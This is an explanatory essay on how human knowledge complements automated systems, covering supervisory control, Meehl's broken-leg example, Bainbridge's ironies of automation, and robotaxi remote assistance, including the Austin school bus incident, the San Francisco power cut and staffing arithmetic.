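# Human knowledge as a complement to automated systems: supplying missing data, deciding when to automate and adjusting settings

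## What people can add to an automated system

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Cruise control holds a car at a steady speed, an insulin pump doses its wearer through the night, and forecasting software estimates how much a shop should order. Each acts on the inputs its designers gave it and works well only in the conditions they built it for. People often know things about the surroundings that the system can't detect, and engineers have long looked for ways to use that knowledge without making a person do the whole task.

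*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defined supervisory control as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. People doing this work can contribute knowledge by supplying missing data, deciding when to automate and adjusting settings.

One thing people can add is a missing fact. Sheridan and Hennessy described a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. The relay that shuts the doors has no input for an approaching passenger. Facts that bear on a decision and that a person has but the system lacks are called side information. The lift operator uses hers to override the system, which means replacing or correcting its output. A person can also enter a fact as an input and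 leave the system to act on it. For example, a householder can tell the heating controller that the house will be empty for a week, or a remote worker can tell a robotaxi that the road ahead is closed.

A person can also judge when to use automation. Cruise control will hold 100 kilometres an hour even on ice, so a sensible driver leaves it off when the road freezes.

Finally, people can change a system's settings from time to time. A setting is a parameter, such as a target, a limit or a ratio, that people can alter without redesigning the system. For example, a gardener with a watering timer lengthens the watering in June and shortens it again in September, but doesn't need to adjust the timer between those dates.

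People can make all three contributions when the machine is working as its makers intended, as the relay, the cruise control and the timer were. Monitoring for faults is different because the person watches for a machine that has stopped doing its job. Emergencies differ mainly in how much time they allow. Sheridan and Hennessy divided a supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it while making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Deciding what to automate falls under planning, changing settings under monitoring, and breaking into the automatic process to deal with an emergency under intervening. Designers often prefer a machine for emergency interventions. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that in a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger the main safeguards in an extreme abnormality and the operators take the follow-up actions.

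The same observation can serve more than one of these purposes. In *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt recount how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its navigation system lost the satellite signal and began to estimate the ship's position from speed and heading alone. For more than 24 hours the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on course. Signals from nearby boats, lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water all pointed to shallows, but the chart used none of this information. If the crew had heeded any of these signs, it would have supplied the missing fact about the ship's position and exposed the fault.

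### The operating envelope and the operational design domain

To judge whether conditions suit an automated system, a person needs some idea of its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it performs acceptably with given settings. For the watering timer on its June setting, the envelope might be dry weather between 20 and 28 degrees. Outside that range, the plants get too little or too much water.

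A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its maker designed it to operate in. The term was first used for road vehicles. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, takes its definition from the engineering society SAE International. It lists the kinds of condition an ODD may include: environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For example, a maker might state that its shuttle runs on mapped city streets, by day, at up to 50 kilometres an hour.

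An ODD is therefore a statement of intent, unlike an operating envelope, which describes how the vehicle actually performs. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the ODD as a way for manufacturers to express what they designed a vehicle's automation to do. Showing that the vehicle does this takes evidence. The University of York's guidance *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* says a developer must show that the vehicle operates safely in the stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough in the stated conditions may have to narrow them.

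The ODD and the envelope can differ in either direction. Suppose the shuttle's maker includes rain in the ODD, but spray from lorries blinds the cameras in a downpour. The ODD then covers conditions outside the envelope, and someone who relies on it will send the shuttle out on a day when it fails. Or suppose the shuttle drives perfectly well at night, but the maker never tested it after dark and left night out. The ODD then omits conditions inside the envelope, and the owner loses service for no gain in safety. A person who has watched the shuttle for a year may know about the spray, which the maker's document will omit until somebody revises it.

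Usage of these terms varies, especially at sea. Lloyd's Register, the ship classification society, treats a ship's operational envelope as an extension of its operational design domain (ODD) that adds the configurations of the ship's systems, the transitions between them, and the division of tasks between crew and automation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, in effect from 1 July, according to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*. The code lists the operational envelope and the ODD as separate terms under one heading. NIST has proposed an "operating envelope specification" for cars, a structured description of the driving environment. Engineers could use it to calculate how a vehicle will perform there, and owners and operators could use it to decide whether conditions suit automated driving. In all these usages, a maker's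 list of conditions is not enough by itself to settle whether a system should run today.

### The broken leg

The best-known example of side information comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared expert judgement with statistical formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, however good its record.

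Even a good formula can miss the effect of a broken leg. Broken legs are so rare that the cases used to build the formula may not have included any, and a statistician cannot estimate a weight for a variable that never changes in the data. The observer can improve on the formula without a better theory of why people go to the cinema. She can be sure that the man's leg is broken, and the effect on the outcome is so large that she does not have to weigh it against his age or habits.

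Meehl also warned that people see such exceptions too often. Someone allowed to overrule a formula in exceptional cases soon finds many of them, such as a patient who seems unusually determined or a parolee who has an unusually good job waiting. Most of these facts have only a modest influence, or the formula already reflects them through another variable.

A hypothetical case shows how quickly mistaken overrides do damage. A formula predicts 1,000 cinema visits and is right about 900 of them. Five of its 100 errors involve people with broken legs, and the observer corrects all five. She also mistakes 50 ordinary cases for exceptions and overrides the formula there. The formula was right in about 45 of those cases, so she spoils 45 correct predictions and fixes five wrong ones. The total of correct predictions falls from 900 to 865. Where both kinds of error matter equally, overrides improve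 the result only if more than half of them are right.

Studies comparing human forecasters with formulas give some support to Meehl's warning. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, collected 136 studies in which people and formulas predicted the same kinds of outcome, from medical diagnoses to parole violations and bankruptcies. They counted a study for one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the human judges did better in eight. In most of the studies the judges had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more information than the judges. Grove and Meehl could find nothing that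 the eight exceptions had in common, and attributed them to chance combined with the judges' extra information.

Extra information can do little to improve people's predictions. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year students' marks from two numbers, an aptitude score and the school record. The counsellors had both numbers, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's marks as well as the equation did, but did worse than it for men.

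These results are strong evidence against the belief that a person who knows more will predict better. They are weaker evidence against Meehl's observer, who usually accepts the formula's forecast and departs from it only for a rare, decisive fact, such as a broken leg. Sarbin's counsellors had a great deal of mildly relevant material, which is hard to weigh by eye, but Grove and Meehl mention no decisive facts of this kind. The 136 studies compared people's own forecasts with a formula's and did not measure the effect of occasional departures from the formula. Statistical tests on a record of past decisions can determine whether a particular person's departures add anything.

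### Whether to automate now

Mistakes are seldom equally harmful, and the difference affects how good a person's knowledge has to be. For example, someone might have to decide each morning whether to switch a system on. Running it in unsuitable conditions causes a loss of 100, while leaving it off in suitable conditions causes a loss of 1, the value of the day's missed work. The other two outcomes cause no loss.

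Let p be the probability that conditions are unsuitable. Switching the system on has an expected cost of 100 × p. Leaving it off has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p), because stopping is a waste only when conditions are good. Automation therefore has the lower expected cost when 100p < 1 − p, or p < 1/101, which is just under 1%. In general, the threshold is the cost of a needless stop divided by the sum of the two costs, so it falls as the cost of an accident rises.

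If conditions are unsuitable on 2% of days and nobody can tell which, the best policy is never to switch the system on, even though it would work properly on the other 98%. This is because 2% is about twice the threshold. Leaving the system off leads to an average loss of 0.98 a day, compared with 2 for running it every day.

A person who can often pick out the bad days can reduce the average loss. Suppose she misses 5% of the bad days and raises a false alarm on 2% of the good ones, and the system runs whenever she gives the all-clear. Missed bad days add 0.02 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.10 to the average loss, and false alarms add 0.98 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.0196, for a total of about 0.12.

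| Policy | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| Run the system every day | 2.00 |
| Never run it | 0.98 |
| Run it when the person gives the all-clear | 0.12 |
| Run it with perfect knowledge of conditions | 0 |

Her report is worth 0.86 a day, the difference between 0.98 and 0.12, and the owner should pay no more than that for it. It has this value because it moves the probability of unsuitable conditions across the threshold. After an all-clear, that probability drops from 2% to about 0.1%, which is low enough to run the system. After an alarm, it rises to about 49%. The owner should heed every alarm, even though about half are false, because a needless stop costs so little.

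Her report becomes worthless at a much lower rate of missed bad days than of false alarms. If m is the share of bad days she misses, following her report costs 2m + 0.0196, which equals the 0.98 cost of never running the system when m is about 0.48. At that point she still catches more than half of bad days and almost never raises a false alarm, but an all-clear from her leaves the chance of bad conditions at exactly 1/101, so the owner gains nothing by acting on it. If she missed only 5% of bad days, she could raise false alarms on nearly 90% of good days before her report lost its value.

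The arithmetic requires knowing her error rates, which are hard to learn. Only about 20 in a thousand days are bad. A person who misses 5% of those will miss one on average, and a person who misses 15% will miss three, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. In practice people rely on their impressions of each other and of the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. They cited a 1982 experiment in which fairly inexperienced operators let a computer do a task even though they had evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

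### Why changing a setting widens the envelope

Adjusting an automated system's settings changes the range of conditions it can handle, while switching it on or off leaves that range as it is. Suppose a gardener's watering timer delivers 100 litres a day, and the plants stay healthy as long as their true need is within 10% of the setting, from 90 to 110 litres. A setting of 120 covers needs from 108 to 132 litres, and a setting of 145 covers 130.5 to 159.5. None of these settings covers the whole summer, but a gardener who moves between them can meet any need from 90 to 159.5 litres.

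In general, each setting has its own region of conditions in which the system performs acceptably, and a system that somebody adjusts can handle the conditions in all of those regions. At any one moment it still tolerates only the conditions in its current region, so the person must change the setting before conditions leave that region. Timing is easier where regions overlap. While the plants need 109 litres, both the old setting and the next one work, so the gardener can change over on any convenient day. Adjustment can't help with conditions that fall outside every region. If the plants have a fungus that watering makes worse, no setting will work, and the gardener can only turn the timer off.

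How often a person must reset an automated system depends on how fast conditions change. If a setting tolerates a change of 10% and conditions drift by 2% of their starting value each week, somebody must reset the system at least every 10 ÷ 2 = 5 weeks. This assumes that each reset matches current conditions exactly. If the person's estimate of those conditions can be off by 2%, the new setting may start out 2% wrong in the direction of the drift. That leaves a margin of 8%, so the longest safe interval falls to 8 ÷ 2 = 4 weeks. If the estimate can be off by 10%, the error alone could use up the whole tolerance, and no reset schedule would be safe.

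Resetting the timer more often than necessary does not always help. One week after a perfect reset, conditions have moved by only 2%, and the person may introduce an error at least that large by resetting again. The calculation also assumes steady drift. If a heatwave raises the plants' need for water by 15% overnight, a four-week schedule fails on the first day, and the gardener has to notice the change herself. A soil moisture sensor wired to the timer could both make the regular adjustments and respond to sudden changes. People are useful here only as long as they can judge the drift and the system cannot.

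### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Both calculations treated the person's knowledge as fixed, with 5% of bad days missed and estimates off by 2%. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gave reasons to expect that knowledge to get worse once the automation works well. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of industrial plants such as chemical works and also drew examples from the flight deck.

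She argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable tries to remove them from the process, but still leaves them the tasks he cannot think how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of jobs, often the hardest ones, and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone will manage them. Automation has also taken away the routine work through which operators used to learn the process and stay familiar with it.

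Bainbridge argued that manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when he has to take over, which is likely to be when something unusual has gone wrong. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need a picture of what the process is currently doing. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form one, but a person called to an alarm doesn't have that time.

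Monitoring an automated system is a poor substitute for operating it. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer was installed because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

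Much of this concerns faults and emergencies, and it affects some of the contributions people make during normal operation more than others. The lift operator sees the passenger even if she has never closed the doors by hand. People who are out of practice can still supply facts from outside the process if they are in a position to notice them, but automation can also take them out of that position. Lee and Seppelt describe paper mills that moved their operators from the factory floor to control rooms, where they could no longer feel the vibrations, hear the machines or smell the process. Many of the operators had relied on these cues.

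Judging whether conditions suit the system, and estimating how far they have drifted, depend much more directly on knowing the process. Bainbridge also pointed out that an automatic controller, by counteracting disturbances as they arise, can hide a worsening trend until the trend is too large for it to correct. The person who should have changed the setting weeks earlier will have seen only steady readings. In the earlier examples, if losing contact with the process raises the error in her estimates from 2% to 6%, the longest safe interval between resets falls from four weeks to two. If it raises the share of bad days she misses from 5% to 25%, the average daily cost rises from 0.12 to 0.52.

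Bainbridge mostly recommended practice. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impossible, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. According to Lee and Seppelt, some airline pilots switch off the autopilot now and then on their own initiative to maintain their flying skills. Practice costs money, which is hardest to justify where operators almost never have to intervene, but Bainbridge thought those operators might need the most training.

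## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for missing facts

When the software driving a robotaxi, a taxi with no driver on board, encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question to a person at a screen, perhaps in another country, who answers it. Bainbridge's plant operators, by contrast, had to watch a process and notice for themselves when to intervene. Giving a driverless vehicle information or advice from elsewhere, without driving it, is called remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared this work at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, to that of a dispatcher who supports a human driver, for example when a road is unexpectedly closed.

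Because the car asks for help, nobody has to watch it constantly, a task people do badly when help is seldom needed. But it becomes harder to understand the situation before stepping in, another difficulty Bainbridge described, because a remote agent has only a few seconds to make sense of a street they may never have seen.

### How a Waymo car gets an answer

Ryan McNamara, head of operations at Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, described how its cars request help from remote staff in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. The software sends a request when more context might help, even if it could confidently continue without it. The request goes to an available agent certified for that kind of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether anyone is still in the car or whether the cabin is clean. Harder ones include how to get round an obstacle.

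While the agent looks, the software stays in control of the car and keeps working on the problem. McNamara wrote that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If an answer arrives in time, the software can use or reject it. The agent then returns to a pool to wait for the next request, which will probably come from a different car.

In one example McNamara gave, an agent suggested a route, but the car delayed taking it because its sensors had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. Waymo also has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

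Waymo published its staffing figures in *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. A team based only in the United States handles collisions and calls from the police.

A message's median one-way travel time is 150 milliseconds from the US centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad, so a question and its answer together spend roughly 0.3 seconds in transit for the US centres and 0.5 seconds for the others. McNamara said the whole exchange, including the time the agent takes to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds", so distance adds only a small part of the delay. Most of the delay is the time the agent takes to read the scene, during which a bus can put out its stop arm or a pedestrian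 can step off the kerb.

These figures also limit how much help the cars can receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gives about 400,000 paid rides a week. If every agent were busy the whole time, each ride would get an average of less than two minutes of human attention. The real figure must be lower, but Waymo treats it as a trade secret.

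### What other companies let their agents do

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026. His staff compared the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published in March. The table combines that comparison with the companies' letters.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
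| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes | Michigan | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it, and drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
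| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla goes furthest, letting its agents take direct control of a car that has stopped or nearly stopped, as a last resort. The company argues that this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Because the agent is then driving the car, this no longer counts as remote assistance.

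The companies also differ in what they disclose about the agent's view. Motional's agents can use the car's outside cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. Zoox's agents see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and they also see the software's planned action. McNamara's letter does not describe what Waymo's agents see on their screens.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help, and his office concluded that the public cannot judge how autonomous the cars are. McNamara replied that the number of requests means little because the software resolves most of them by itself. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't apply to the share of sessions that ended with a person changing the car's plan, which Markey also asked for and Waymo withheld.

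Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026. The company attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. It also trains its software on plans that people have reviewed, so that the software needs less help of the same kind later. The percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell, but they suggest that some kinds of side information are needed only temporarily.

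Markey's office was troubled by how much delays varied, and cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledged that no study or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. An agent steering a moving car needs a live picture, but an agent answering a question about a stationary car can usually work from an older one. Zoox argued that even stale information would do no harm, because its car would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality. Every other company similarly said its software would disregard dangerous advice.

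### The wrong answer in Austin

An incident in Texas casts doubt on that assurance. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating it and has published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. It was daylight and the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop, and Texas law required it to stay stopped.

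Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo software sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane beside the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

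The NTSB has established that the car stopped correctly, that the agent's answer was wrong, and that the car moved off after receiving it. It has not yet determined the probable cause. The order of events suggests that the answer prompted the car to move, and Markey's office interprets it that way. However, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator a month before the incident, describes a defect that made cars stop for a school bus and then set off again while its signals were still on. Waymo had already installed the remedy, but if it was incomplete, the car might have moved without an answer.

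The NTSB also has not explained what the agent could see. The agent may have had moving video or only a single frame, in which a flashing light can look unlit. A passing car may have hidden the stop arms. The wording of the question could also have contributed. The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have answered either part.

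Two of the questions Markey's office raised look less important. It asked whether the agent held a US driving licence, but the agents who lack one work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. It also asked whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. The usual delay from a US centre is 0.15 seconds, far too short to matter here, though the NTSB has not published the delay for this call.

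The office's remaining question, why the car followed unsafe guidance, is harder to answer. McNamara wrote that the software rejects suggested paths that are unsafe in current conditions, as it did when it waited for the cyclist. That kind of check compares the suggested path with the obstacles the sensors detect. If the lane past the school bus was clear, as it may well have been, the check would have found nothing wrong. The agent had supplied a false fact, which the software can catch only if it gives enough weight to its own evidence on the same point.

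A made-up example shows how much weight the software should give an agent's answer. Suppose that after stopping, the software estimates a 95% chance that the signals are active, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active in 950, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 19 of those. In the other 50, they correctly answer "No" 49 times. The software therefore receives 68 "No" answers, and in 19 of those cases, or 28%, children may be crossing. If passing a bus with active signals is a hundred times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are active is below about 1%. Agents would have to make fewer than one mistake in 1,900 answers to bring it that low.

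Even if the software had initially put the chance of active signals at 50%, a "No" from an agent who was right 98% of the time would still leave a 2% chance that they were active. On these numbers, a "No" would justify looking again but not driving on. Waymo has not published how its software combines its own estimate with the agent's answer.

At the start of September 2026, the NTSB's page on the case still carried only the preliminary text of 3 March. The wider inquiry grew on 9 November, when NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents came after the date on which Waymo considered the remedy complete. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March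 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, though a citation requires somebody to record the violation and pursue it. None of these counts separates cases in which an agent gave a wrong answer from those in which the car set off on its own, so the share of the problem due to remote assistance is still unknown.

### The San Francisco power cut

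Three weeks before an agent in Austin gave a prompt but wrong answer, the cars in San Francisco had waited too long for any answer. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the power company PG&E cut electricity to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went out across it.

Waymo had designed its software to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the software sometimes asked an agent to confirm before a car crossed. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, says the company had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service and told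 the cars to pull over.

City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. The figure may count stoppages rather than separate cars, because 1,500 cars would be half the fleet Waymo had across six cities two months later. In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve a car by hand, and the city's emergency crews handled at least two of those.

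At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The surge also slowed Waymo's telephone line for emergency crews, and in one case the city waited almost an hour for a response. Company representatives apologised but declined to tell the supervisors how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many agents there were per operating car.

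Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered three explanations, which he labelled as speculation, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have brought down the wireless network, so that no advice could reach the cars. The agents might have sent advice that the software would not accept. Or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once there were more than the staff could handle, which could make delays far longer than the staff shortage alone would. Waymo's description of a backlog fits the third explanation best, but a shortage of agents alone would also have caused a backlog.

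Smith also asked what a car does while it waits for an answer. A late answer delays the passenger, and if the car is standing in a traffic lane rather than parked or moving safely, it also delays everybody behind it. Smith had seen photographs of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Interiano wrote that an Aurora lorry whose request goes unanswered carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. McNamara described something similar for Waymo cars that lose their connection. In a backlog, however, the connection still works and the answer is late, so a rule for lost connections might not apply.

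### Why average staffing was not enough

A workforce large enough for most days can fall short within minutes. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds. One agent can then handle 120 requests an hour, and 70 agents can handle 8,400.

If each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour on an ordinary day, the requests keep about 25 agents busy on average. One car might meet a delivery van and another a fallen branch. Because these events are unrelated, the requests tend to be spread out over time, and the number of busy agents would usually stay between about 15 and 35. A manager looking at these records might reasonably conclude that 70 agents were too many.

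In a power cut, all the requests have the same cause. If 1,000 cars each sent one every five minutes as they reached junctions where the traffic lights were out, they would send 12,000 requests an hour against a capacity of 8,400. At that rate, the backlog would grow by 3,600 an hour, and a request sent at the end of the first hour would wait about 26 minutes.

The backlog would not grow without limit, because a car waiting for an answer does not reach another junction. Suppose each car drives for five minutes after an answer, then stops and asks again. The agents can release 8,400 cars an hour, or 140 a minute, so 700 cars are moving at any moment and the other 300 are stopped. Agents are dealing with 70 of the stopped cars, and the other 230 are waiting their turn, for about a minute and a half each.

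That is a short wait for a passenger but a serious obstruction if the cars are standing in junctions. The delay also grows quickly when agents take longer to answer, as they may when the picture shows a police officer directing traffic at a crowded junction. At 60 seconds a request, the agents release only 70 cars a minute, which leaves 350 cars moving and 650 standing still. Because stopped cars block the cars behind them, the agents also have to work out which one to release first.

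Hiring more people would help, but the company would also have to pay them on days without a power cut. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary, which reduces the number of questions. This works only if the company notices the surge in questions early, because cars already on the road still have to cross junctions without working traffic lights or find somewhere to park.

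Waymo's main remedy was to make many of the questions unnecessary. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". When an agent confirms that a signal is dark because of a power cut, that fact applies to every car in the district. Sending it once, from a source that covers the whole area, replaces thousands of separate checks at individual junctions and takes no longer for 1,000 cars than for ten.

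A shared input can replace remote staff only for facts that all the cars need. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that Saturday, and a map of the power cut can't show which ones. An error in a shared input also affects more cars than an agent's mistake. If the data wrongly marked a district as without power, every car there would receive the same error at once, though a lit signal in view of the cameras should be enough to correct it. When it announced the update, Waymo didn't report how much it had reduced the number of requests. At the hearing, the company added that it had given its emergency-line dispatchers more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

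### What yes-or-no prompts leave out

In both incidents, the robotaxi asked the agent to confirm something rather than to describe the scene. Critics of computer advisers objected to this division of work long before robotaxis existed. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods considered a hypothetical expert system, a program that diagnoses problems in place of a specialist. The program decides which facts it needs, asks the user to fetch them, and produces a solution that the user can accept or reject. Woods argued that its designers had used the person as an interface between the machine and its surroundings.

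Woods expected poor results from this arrangement. Earlier research on people working with machines had found that performance can suffer when the machine controls the exchange. He also cited studies by Alty and Coombs of people who went to human advisers. In the unsatisfactory consultations, the adviser took charge, asked for specific facts, thought the matter over and gave an answer with little explanation. A person who only answers questions can't bring up an important fact that nobody asked about.

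Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) later applied this concern to technicians using an expert system to find faults. Their paper, *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine*, contrasts technicians who only answered the machine's questions with those who took an active part in the diagnosis. Like the first group, the agent in Novi only answered the machine's question. The question determined in advance which facts about the scene mattered, and the reply could not include anything else, such as a child on the kerb or a poor view of the bus.

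An agent in a more active role might describe what was in front of the car, report being unable to tell, or instruct the software to wait and check again. Waymo could also split the Austin question in two, so that a "No" had only one meaning, and show the agent the software's own estimate. If the software's estimate was 95% for active signals, an agent who saw it would probably look harder before contradicting it, but some agents would simply agree, and their answers would add no information.

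Woods wrote about systems whose users had to filter the machine's solutions, and noted that researchers knew very little about how well people do this. In remote assistance, the software filters the person's answers, and the public knows equally little about how well that works. Woods suggested treating the first decision-maker's output as evidence to weigh, rather than as a solution to accept or reject. In the Austin bus calculation, treating the agent's "No" this way showed that the car should have stayed where it was.

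He also distinguished a second opinion that repeats the first from one that draws on something different. An agent who sees only the car's camera images has no new view of the street, but can interpret those images better and apply general knowledge of how buses and drivers behave. If glare hides the stop arms from the camera, the agent and the software will probably make the same mistake, so their agreement should not reassure anyone.

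Woods analysed an imagined system and did not measure how often such prompts go wrong. The prompts also have a practical advantage, because a "Yes" or "No" takes less time than a fuller description. In the power-cut example, increasing the time per request from 30 to 60 seconds more than doubled the number of cars standing still. A company that gave its agents a more active part in every request would need more agents.

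The sensible choice depends on the question. When traffic lights go dark, cars send thousands of similar requests at once, and agents can send most of what they know about the lights to the whole fleet in a single message. Cars send far fewer requests about school buses, a wrong answer can kill a child, and waiting causes very little delay because the bus soon moves on. If the sensors can detect when the stop arms fold away, the car can wait for that without asking anyone.

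## Deciding when and where robotaxis should run

A remote agent helps a single robotaxi past an obstacle, but someone else has to decide whether the cars should be on that road and whether a storm is bad enough to keep the whole fleet parked.

### Who can keep a robotaxi off the road

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the operational design domain in which a company may run driverless cars. A map in the files of the state's Public Utilities Commission shows the larger area of Northern California that the DMV approved for Waymo on 21 November 2025. Waymo still needed the commission's separate approval to expand to San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Regulators can also revoke permits. Cruise, once a rival of Waymo, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according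 to the California State Assembly.

Waymo makes the daily decisions within the permitted area. Its recall filings mention a Field Safety Committee, which reviews incidents and restricts where the cars may drive, and a Safety Board, which decides on recalls. Staff can change the cars' maps so that routes avoid a particular road, or set weather limits that keep the cars off risky roads during heavy rain. They can also take the cars off all freeways or suspend service across a city. Because Waymo owns every car, a change can reach the whole fleet within a day.

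New state rules give emergency officials a quicker method. They can send the company an electronic request that marks out an area, and within two minutes the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This suits a fire on one block, where officials know exactly which streets they need.

| Who | Information they may have first | What they can do |
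|---|---|---|
| The car's software | Water, cones or a bus in front of the car | Slow down, stop, change route, request help |
| Waymo's staff | Reports from the whole fleet, known software faults | Change maps, set weather limits, close freeways, suspend service |
| City and emergency officials | Street closures, streets that tend to flood | Clear an area, ask for a wider pause |
| School districts | Bus routes and times, film from cameras on buses | Ask for a pause |
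| The state DMV | Police reports, the results of earlier fixes | Restrict or withdraw permits |
| NHTSA | Incidents across the country | Investigate, oversee recalls |

### Floods in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed, says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car into a creek. This was the second such incident in the city within two weeks, according to Electrek (2026).

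This car's sensors had already detected the water, so a bystander's report of it would have added nothing useful. The fault was in the response, because on faster roads the software might slow the car for a flooded lane without stopping it.

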